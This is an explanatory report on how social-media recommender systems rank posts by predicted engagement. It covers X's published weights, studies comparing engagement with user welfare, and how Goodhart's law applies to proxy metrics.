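# Engagement metrics in recommender systems and their relation to attention, trust and human development

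## What does a recommender optimise, and what does the metric stand for?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs, news articles or products, for each person who uses a service. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query, so it can show people things they do not know to search for, such as this morning's news. Most large social platforms now use one for their main feed. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021.

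Engagement means an action that a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching for some seconds. Its simplest measure is the click-through rate, the fraction of an item's appearances on a screen that lead to a click. Few people would say that a click is worth much in itself. Engineers optimise clicks as a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure. Much of the argument about social media depends on what that goal is and whose it is, and neither is as obvious as it looks.

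### From billions of posts to one list

Meta (2023) described how it engineered Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for something new, and the order of steps is typical of large platforms. A large model cannot examine billions of posts each time someone opens the app, so the first step, retrieval, cuts the pool to a few thousand candidates. One common method uses a pair of neural networks. The first turns what the company knows about a user into a list of numbers, and the second does the same for a post. Engineers train the pair so that the two lists are close together when the user is likely to engage with the post. Engagement therefore affects which posts become candidates before ranking begins, and a post unlike anything the user has reacted to may never be included.

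Ranking then happens in two passes. A light model narrows the thousands of candidates to the best hundred or so by predicting which ones a heavier model would rank highest. For each of these, the heavier model estimates the probability that the user will click, like, press "see less" and so on. Facebook's main feed uses a larger set of such estimates, produced by more than 100 prediction models according to Meta's public description. A last step adjusts the results, for instance by removing harmful material or separating posts from the same author.

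The user reacts to the list, and the reactions become new training data. On Explore, Meta can retrain its models every hour. Because people can react only to the items that earlier predictions selected, this feedback loop collects no reactions to the rest.

### The value function

A set of probabilities does not yet give an order. Engineers combine them in a value function, which in its usual form is a weighted sum:

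score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

P(action) is the estimated chance that this user will take the action on this item. Each w is a positive or negative weight that the company sets.

Take two invented posts. Post A is a quarrel and post B is a useful guide to mending a tap. For one user, the model gives A a click probability of 0.30 and a comment probability of 0.05, and gives B 0.18 and 0.01. A click carries a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. Then:

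- A scores 1 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.80
- B scores 1 × 0.18 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.28

The quarrel (A) ranks first. Clicks account for 0.12 of its lead and comments for 0.40, although only one reader in twenty would comment. The score does not depend on whether anybody mended a tap. Suppose the company also subtracts 30 times the predicted probability of "see less", which is 0.02 for A and 0.002 for B. A's score drops to 0.20 and B's to 0.22, so the guide (B) now ranks narrowly first, even though only the formula has changed.

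Companies rarely publish their weights. X did so on 13 August 2026, for its For You feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report | −234 |

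The weights in X's code multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not running totals of likes and reports. People who read the code soon announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this mistake. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.01 to the score and the possible report subtracts a little under 0.005. A large weight may only mean that the action is rare, so the table of weights alone doesn't show a company's priorities. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the same code that its author made with AI help, counts about sixty predictions. One is viewing time, weighted at 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of expected viewing add as much to the score as a certain like.

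X also adjusts each post's score after computing the sum. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, and lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to as little as a quarter of its original value. A feed described as "ranked by engagement" is therefore partly ranked by other things, which complicates attempts to measure what engagement ranking does.

The weights also change over time. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by the New York University research centre CSMaP, analysed the code that Twitter released in 2023. Taken at face value, that code counted a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75. In the 2026 table, a reply counts as much as five reposts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes such changes as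 routine, and Twitter had already revised its file once before that analysis was published.

Published code has limits as evidence. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called an earlier version of X's code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release discloses much more, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule-breaking. The ranking score also combines the weights with predicted probabilities for each user, and without those probabilities an outsider cannot work out what any given person's feed contains.

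### Four meanings of "maximise"

People often say that platforms maximise engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a daylong workshop with participants from seven large content-ranking platforms and from universities. It distinguishes four levels at which a company can be said to maximise something. The last column below applies the claim about engagement to each level. An impression is one showing of one item, and a holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on an older version of the product for comparison.

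| Level | Use | Typical measures | "We maximise engagement" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of impressions that break the rules | The company judges its success by clicks and comments |
| Holdback objective | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality | The team's changes, taken together, raised activity |
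| Launch objective | Whether to release a feature, after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality | A feature goes out if it raises clicks |
| Value function | The order of items in one person's feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Items that the user will probably act on come first |

For most large platforms, the slogan is roughly true in the bottom row but mostly false in the top row, where executives care instead about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Companies usually measure this by daily active users. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that leaders would generally give up significant amounts of engagement for a small gain in retention. He also points out that listed platforms tend to publish their number of active users every quarter, and that he knows of none that publishes total engagement. The middle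 rows are mixed. Individual teams often have short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

The difference matters because the same change can improve a metric at one level and worsen a metric at another. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. A two-week launch test that measured clicks would have led YouTube to reject the change.

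Tuning connects the levels. Meta says Explore has hundreds of adjustable parameters, including the value-function weights. Engineers can choose a goal metric, limit how far other metrics may fall, and run a search procedure that tests settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month. The weight of 10 on a comment in the example above may therefore be the number that did best on the goal metric in a test, rather than someone's judgment that comments are valuable. In that case, the choice of goal metric matters more than the weight.

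### Why platforms use engagement

Even if companies want retention, they do not rank by it directly, because no single post has a visible effect on whether someone returns next month. Cunningham calls this effect an item's "retentiveness" and notes that analysts cannot observe it and can only infer it from experiments. Platforms can record engagement for a particular user and item within seconds, and they collect enormous amounts of it. Engagement is also fairly easy to predict. In many cases the best predictors are how often the user has engaged with similar items in the past and how often other users have engaged with this one. Surveys about single items give a different kind of information, but platforms show them for only a small fraction of impressions.

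The industry has no settled method for deciding how much each action should count if the aim is retention. Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so companies can test only a few of the possible sets of weights. Past data is plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ in many other ways from people who do not. Workshop participants shared a rule of thumb that effortful actions predict return visits better than idle ones. A long comment is a stronger sign than a short one, and bookmarking an item or following its author are good signs too.

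Platforms also want engagement because one user's activity can benefit others. A comment on a post makes the platform a little more worthwhile for the person who wrote the post and for people who read the comment. Cunningham says that platforms will therefore accept a small loss of retention in an experiment if engagement increases.

The main evidence that engagement ranking works, in the companies' sense of the word, comes from comparisons with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Cunningham and colleagues list three public cases:

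- In 2018 Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed. Time spent was down 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.
- In 2020 Facebook and Instagram ran similar experiments around the US election, with average falls in time spent of 20% and 10% over three months.
- Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016. A 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich found that they had about 38% fewer impressions a day.

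These are large effects by the standards of the industry, where a change of a fraction of a percent can be worth having. Cunningham puts the usual range at 1% to 9% for daily active users and at 10% or more for time spent. He also reports that in the 2018 test, Facebook's own weighted count of comments, shares and other interactions, which the ranking targeted most directly, fell by about 20% without the ranking, compared with 3% for time spent.

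These comparisons prove less than people on either side sometimes claim. The ordinary feed in each experiment used many ranking terms besides predicted engagement, so the difference between the feeds is not the effect of engagement ranking alone. The chronological feeds were not purely chronological either. In 2018 Facebook still applied its diversity rules, moved posts up when they received new comments, and demoted harmful material. The researchers also measured only the viewers. If everybody had a chronological feed, authors would post different things and friends would be online at different hours, but these effects don't appear when only a small group of users switches. Cunningham expects such network effects to make the true gap in use larger, which is plausible, but an experiment of this design cannot confirm it.

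I think two further cautions are important, because the industry sounds more confident than the public evidence justifies.

The published figures are for time spent and impressions. Neither of the Meta experiments reported an effect on daily active users, so the claim about retention, which executives are said to want, rests mainly on what platform staff told the workshop and on Cunningham's own account. The comparison is also with date order, a weak baseline. It shows that engagement ranking keeps people on an app longer than no ranking does, but not that it outperforms ranking by something else.

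### The wider game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A recommender operates inside such a game. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers from universities and industry, identifies consumers, creators, platforms and people who do not use the service as stakeholders in a recommender. From here on, "the wider game" means the interaction among users, creators, advertisers, rival platforms and public institutions, with the recommender's objective as one of its rules.

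Users want diversion, news, contact with friends and sometimes to learn something. Creators want an audience and recognition. Some also want an income, but according to Cunningham most post for pleasure and expect no money. Advertisers want the attention of likely buyers, next to material that won't embarrass them. The platform wants retention and revenue, and its rivals compete for the same users' time and the same creators. Regulators, politicians, journalists and app stores can put pressure on a company over abusive or misleading posts, and investors watch the user numbers. Bystanders are affected too, such as voters who have never opened the app but live under the government its users help elect.

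The value function matters to all of them because it determines whose posts get seen. If one person wrote both the quarrel and the guide to taps, she will notice that the quarrel reached far more people, and she may well write another next week. That changes the pool of candidates for the next round of predictions. An experiment that tracks only viewers does not measure this change.

Meta's engineers call their formula an approximation of the value that a post brings to a user. According to the company's public description of Facebook's feed, it combines many predictions because no single one measures that value perfectly. Combining them helps only if their errors differ. If a quarrel draws more clicks, comments and viewing time than it deserves, adding the three together will not correct for it. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) summarises a Stanford-led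 study of X's feed that found a shared error of this kind, in which outrage was mistaken for interest. The general problem is known in economics as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target.

This report considers attention, trust and development, and no platform has a button for users to report any of them. Attention is a person's ability to spend time and concentration on what they would choose on reflection. Trust covers justified confidence in news and institutions, and also the willingness to deal fairly with people on the other political side. Development is the growth of knowledge, skill and character, especially in young people. Stray and colleagues' list of values includes some close to all three, such as autonomy, accuracy, tolerance and personal growth. They also observe that values are realised over different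 periods, since entertaining material may satisfy a short-term need while informative material brings benefits later. Learning to read a balance sheet or play the violin takes longer than the week or two that a launch test lasts.

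## Why do people click on things they do not value?

Users have no button for reporting what a post was worth to them, so a platform infers most of it from what they do. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, since a person who chose something presumably wanted it. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. The two often agree, as when someone reads a guide to mending a tap to the end and then calls it useful. It is harder to explain why someone would spend forty minutes on quarrels between strangers, say afterwards that she wishes she hadn't, and do the same the next evening.

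A familiar explanation is that platforms profit from users' lapses. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer another that does not depend on profit. The platform in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it can still make them worse off because its engineers mistake behaviour for preference. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away. The host would probably have been right to refill the bowl if it had held salad.

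### A user in two minds

The model has a single user, who sees posts one at a time and has two decision-making systems. The impulsive system reacts only to the current post. If the post appeals to it, the user continues to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive system may prolong the visit.

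Four quantities govern what happens:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value | Average benefit of a post to the reflective system, while its interest lasts |
| q | Span | Chance after each post that the reflective system wants another |
| p | Moreishness | Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive system |
| W | Outside option | What the user gives up, per post, by not doing something else |

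The reflective system stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each of them brings the user a net gain of v − W. After that she gains nothing from further posts, but she cannot leave until one fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average and costs her W each time. Adding the two phases gives:

expected posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

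If the expected welfare is below zero, the reflective system keeps the user away and both quantities are zero.

Take some invented numbers. Let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform's engineers keep every change that lengthens visits, and suppose that these changes affect only p:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Welfare per visit |
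|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Each step down to the fifth row looks like progress to the engineers, but after that the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with a welfare of exactly zero. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey" and say that people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

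Suppose the engineers had instead made the posts interesting for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93 and leaving p at 0. The user would again see 14 posts per visit, but her welfare would be 7 rather than 1. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases by visit length alone.

Moreishness is not always bad for the user, since a gripping post may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, say as 1.5 + 0.4p, her welfare first rises from 5 to a peak of 6, at p = 0.5 and 11 posts per visit. It then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where visits are longest, at between 18 and 19 posts. The engagement data would not show that her welfare peaks at 11 posts.

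Engagement and welfare can diverge even without impulse. Suppose p = 0 and the platform replaces one short guide to taps with a long series that covers the same material slowly. If v falls to 1.2 and q rises to 0.95, the user sees 20 posts instead of 10, and her welfare drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest longer while giving her less per post. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

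The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the mix of posts never changes during a visit, that users do not form habits, and that they correctly estimate what a visit will be worth. The last assumption seems optimistic. A user who kept underestimating the overrun would keep returning to visits that left her worse off, and the platform would not see a sudden exit that could warn it of the problem.

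### What the platform would have to observe

The number of people who visit at all is a useful measure. Users differ in what else they could be doing, so if a change makes the feed more moreish, those with better alternatives stay away while those who remain have longer visits. Rising time per visit combined with a falling number of active users is therefore a bad sign. This partly supports companies that judge themselves by daily active users, but that count can miss a large loss to users. In the first example, the user still comes every time even though she loses four fifths of her benefit as p rises from 0 to 0.8.

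The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the actual visit exceeds the intended one by p/(1 − p) posts, which depends only on moreishness. At p = 0.8, the user wanted ten posts and saw fourteen. This gap is useful to measure but would be a poor thing to minimize, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted time, and because the best setting in the example with gripping posts includes an overrun of one post.

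Design changes can provide evidence without a questionnaire. When a feed suggests a break, a user who is still interested will usually carry on, while one who is merely hooked gets a chance to leave. If many people leave then, the feed is probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that these conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about how a break or autoplay affects people.

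Surveys after a visit seem the most direct method, but people may report more satisfaction after longer visits even when a redesign has made them worse off. In the first example with p = 0.8, the model's formulas imply that satisfaction rises with length among visits of more than about nine posts, because a very long visit usually means that the user stayed interested for a long time. Yet the redesign that raised p to 0.8 removed most of the user's benefit. It is safer to compare the answers of users assigned at random to the old and new designs, and see whether satisfaction moves with engagement.

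### What Twitter's ranking selected and what users said

Kleinberg and colleagues show what could happen, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from a real feed. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the first ten posts from the person's chronological feed. Participants then rated all of these posts in random order.

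The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the typical spread of each measure. The researchers asked about partisanship and the two political sides only for posts that the participant had marked as political.

| Posts | Measure | Ranked minus chronological (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
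| All | Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| All | Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| All | Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| All | Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| All | Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| All | Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| All | Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Political | Anger expressed by the author | +0.75 |
| Political | Anger felt by the reader | +0.37 |
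| Political | Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Political | Hostility towards the reader's opponents (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
| Political | Reader's feeling towards opponents | −0.17 |
| Political | Reader's feeling towards own side | +0.08 |
| Political | Reader wants to see such posts | −0.18 |

The two rows about wanting to see such posts are the most relevant to revealed preference. Across all posts, people liked the ranked selection slightly better than date order, so the audit does not support the claim that engagement ranking fills the whole feed with things people don't want. It does support a narrower claim about political posts. The ranking favoured angry political posts, and participants said they wanted the political posts it selected less than those in the chronological feed. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, since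 they reasoned that pleasant feelings bring people back, but all four emotions rose.

The audit compares posts that Twitter selected by predicted engagement with what people said about them. It did not record what participants clicked, so impulsive clicking is an inference, though a reasonable one because Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed raises time spent. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Some ratings may have been careless, since rating about twenty posts is tedious, but the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and got broadly the same results when the language model GPT-4 judged the posts' emotion, leaning and hostility. Participants also reported their feelings straight after reading each post, and those feelings may not last.

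Milli and colleagues then built a third feed. They scored each post +1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts, breaking ties at random. They did not preregister this analysis and call it exploratory. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-ranked feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

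Most of the drop in partisanship and hostility, however, came from participants rejecting posts by their political opponents and posts that attacked their own side. Posts attacking their opponents stayed about as common as before, and readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading the ranked feed. If people still ask for political posts they agree with after reflection, that preference is not merely an impulse that a survey would filter out.

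That result may partly reflect the small pool of posts, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards either group. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of agreeable posts, so asking people what they want does not inevitably produce the tilt.

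### Taking the toxic posts away

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) changed what people saw in daily use, whereas the audit only compared feeds. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 desktop users, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and gave them a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, without notice, for six weeks. It hid any text for which a classifier predicted that more than 30% of human raters would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people from a discussion.

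The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. A combined index of engagement, covering time, posts, clicks and similar measures, fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations, but time on Facebook dropped by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and Facebook users saw 27% fewer advertisements. Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

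Revealed preference implies that these users were worse off, because they came less and went elsewhere after the researchers removed toxic posts. Alternatively, toxic posts may hold people's attention without pleasing them. Someone may dislike a nasty post and still be unable to resist the comments below it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. They varied how toxic the posts were, recorded who opened the comments, and asked how much each person would need to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. A higher amount suggests a less pleasant experience.

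In a study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although doing so earned them nothing and took time. People also seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. For a post with swearing but no hatred, they found no significant difference in the payment people wanted, and respondents thought it more entertaining than the version without swearing. Toxic posts therefore attract clicks through curiosity, but it is much less certain that they make people worse off. The researchers revised the paper in May 2026, and its abstract now reports the curiosity finding without the earlier statement that engagement and welfare may diverge.

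*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024) sets out a theoretical case for why engagement and value can diverge. A platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful posts if they make people stay longer. A platform that charges a subscription loses that incentive, unless network effects preserve it, because harmful posts reduce what people will pay.

In a later experiment, however, hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts from some of 664 desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness increased by 0.34 SD, and the harm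 was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers conclude that toxic posts often show what friends and allies are arguing about, so removing them cuts people off.

This working paper has a modest sample and a counterintuitive result, so it needs replication. The extension also hid posts that users' friends could still see and presumably still discussed, whereas a platform that reduced toxicity for everyone might not isolate anyone. Still, the paper measures welfare more directly than the other studies in this group, and its result suggests that toxic posts are not simply content that tempts users but that they do not value.

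### The case for trusting choices

Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably cite that experiment, in which people in 2022 used platforms less when they lost toxic posts. If losing them also made people lonelier, their behaviour was a better guide to their welfare than the widespread opinion that such posts are bad for them. A large experiment on an Indian platform offers modest further support. Users' viewing of "good morning" greetings changed in line with how much they had viewed them before, which *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) interprets as a sign that people seek out content they like.

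The best evidence that ranking by behaviour can benefit people comes from shopping. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used a randomised experiment in which a large online retailer replaced a uniform bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers searched and bought more. The researchers then estimated a model of how people search and how the retailer ranked its products. They found that the retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but that personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), who review this result in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, report that the gains were unevenly distributed.

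This result shows that personalised ranking need not harm the people it serves, but it is much weaker evidence about social feeds. Donnelly and colleagues used shoppers' searches and purchases to estimate their surplus, which assumes that purchases reflect value. That is a fair assumption for purchases, which cost money and allow time for second thoughts, but people can tap on a quarrel in a feed without giving anything up at that moment. In Kleinberg's model, shopping would probably count as low in moreishness, so engagement and welfare should rise together anyway. Uğurel and Yabe note that even outside social media, choices can be poor evidence of welfare because of temptation, habit and settling for the first acceptable option.

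A second defence of clicks as a measure of value is that survey answers are also biased. People may describe the reader they would like to be, and those who agree to answer twenty questions about twenty posts may differ from those who refuse. Milli and colleagues could not rule out fatigue, and their rebuilt feed shows that reflective answers can favour one's own political side. But general survey bias can't easily explain why the same participants, answering the same question, slightly preferred the ranked feed overall yet liked its political posts less. The bias would have to affect political posts differently in the two feeds. That is possible, since people may be reluctant to admit a taste for angry politics, and the audit has no independent measure of welfare that could settle the question.

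The charge of paternalism is harder to answer with data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective system's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences. Someone who resolves to read only serious news may, on the whole, be glad to fail. But ranking by clicks is open to the same charge, because it favors the impulsive system whenever the two conflict, and the platform's engineers still decide which actions count and by how much.

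How paternalistic a remedy is also depends on who makes the final choice. A user who adds a break to her own feed is enforcing her own plan, whereas an extension that silently hides posts replaces her judgment with somebody else's. In their mental health paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest a compromise: platforms could label posts above a toxicity threshold and let users decide whether to open them. This respects choice, but the curiosity that led people to open the comments under toxic posts might well lead them to open the labelled posts too.

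## When does pushing harder on a proxy lower the goal behind it?

In one example based on the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a gripping feed served its user best at 11 posts per visit, but engineers who kept lengthening visits would have gone on to 18. Proxies that help at first and harm later are an old problem outside social media. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries looked for monetary quantities that had a stable relationship with inflation and made them targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that statistical patterns tend to fail when policymakers rely on them, an idea now known as Goodhart's law.

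Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much worse a measure gets once it becomes a target. The measure might still be somewhat useful, or it might be useless or harmful to follow, and a platform should act differently in each case.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from choosing items by an inexact score. Suppose a platform ranks 3,000 posts by predicted clicks. The top post is probably good, but its headline probably also exaggerates what the post contains, because quality and exaggeration both raise clicks. Any inexact metric has this problem.

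In extremal failure, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. If one reader in a hundred comments on a typical post, a post that draws comments from three in a hundred may well be more interesting, but one that draws comments from thirty in a hundred is more likely to have started an argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and warns that it is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sudden.

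Causal failure occurs when a platform changes its product to raise the metric. People watch videos longer when they enjoy them, so watch time and enjoyment are correlated. But autoplay raises watch time without making any video more enjoyable, so engineers can no longer infer much about enjoyment from watch time.

Adversarial failure occurs when other people exploit the metric for their own goals. Examples include sellers of fake clicks and followers, and creators who write to suit the ranking formula.

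### Measure, goal and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a very simple model:

M = G + error

Suppose a post's score M is the sum of its real worth G and an error, which is anything that moves the score without changing the worth. Suppose also that G and the error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A post with score m then has an expected worth of m/2, because worth and error contribute equally to the score on average. A score of 4 overstates the post's expected worth by a factor of two, but that worth is still higher than the expected worth of a post that scores 3. Under these assumptions, the platform should select the highest-scoring posts it can.

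Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error move together. The expected worth of posts that score above a high threshold m is then close to m times

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With equal variances the fraction is one half whatever the covariance. If the error has twice the goal's variance and no covariance with it, the fraction drops to a third. It can turn negative only if the error varies more than the goal and tends to be high where the goal is low. But in that case, high scores would go with low worth among ordinary posts as well, and a modest survey would expose the problem.

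Even in this harmless case, a platform could easily conclude that its metric had failed. With equal variances, the correlation between score and worth is 0.71 across all posts, but only about 0.30 within the top 1% by score. The score is a poor guide to which of these top posts is best, although their average worth is still 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, reasonably objects that regressional failure does not seem to be what Goodhart meant. In the normal case, the rule of one half holds as well at the top as in the middle.

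### When the error has a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, but height doesn't. With the goal unchanged, the table compares two error distributions that have the same standard deviation. For the heavy-tailed one (a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³.

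| Score (m) | Expected worth, normal error | Expected worth, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

With the heavy-tailed error, posts that score about 3 are worth the most on average, and posts that score 10 are worth less on average than posts that score 1. A score of 10 is almost always due to a large error, because an error of 9 or 10 is unusual but a worth above 4 almost never occurs. About one post in 4,500 scores above 10, so a pool of a few thousand candidates will often contain one, and the ranking will put it first. With the normal error, a score above 10 would occur about once in a trillion posts.

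A test on ordinary posts could easily miss the difference, because the overall correlation is 0.71 in both columns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that correlation alone between a measure and a goal is not a strong argument that maximising the measure is safe.

If the error is independent of the goal, then as selection gets stricter, expected worth falls back to the average of all posts. The platform loses the benefit of ranking but does no worse than picking at random. It can do worse only if error and worth are linked. For example, if fabricated rumours have the greatest potential to score far above their worth, they will fill the very top of the ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected worth falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when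 the error's tail is lighter, so the damage doesn't depend only on the thickness of the tail.

The result can also reverse when the value of posts has a heavy tail, meaning that a few posts are worth thousands of ordinary ones, as a timely flood warning might be. If the proxy's error has a thinner tail, so that equally extreme errors are rarer, the highest-scoring posts score high mostly because they are valuable.

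### Is viral content the heavy-tailed case?

The error in an engagement metric, meaning the gap between the metric and the goal behind it, could plausibly be heavy-tailed. When people share a post, more people see it and some of them share it again, so small initial differences multiply and a few posts travel much further than the rest. If posts spread because they provoke outrage or surprise, the error has the heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite work on finance and networks in which such feedback loops produce power laws, the standard heavy-tailed distributions. They do not measure the tail in any feed, and they describe part of their discussion as speculative.

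X's published formula is a reason for some caution, because most of its terms multiply a weight by a probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one viewer's score cannot have much of a tail. Any heavy tail is more likely to be in the number of people a post reaches or in the harm it does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also allow for the possibility that the measure may look well behaved while the goal has a long tail on the bad side. In that case, a post with an unremarkable score could still start a panic.

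They also simulate a recommender whose user comes to like whatever she has been shown. In the designers' test, 50 items of exposure weigh as much as her original taste, when in fact 5 are enough. Across 100,000 settings, the test score and her true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best test score (61,099) gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this toy example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how designers can choose a terrible recommender when their test misjudges how exposure changes taste.

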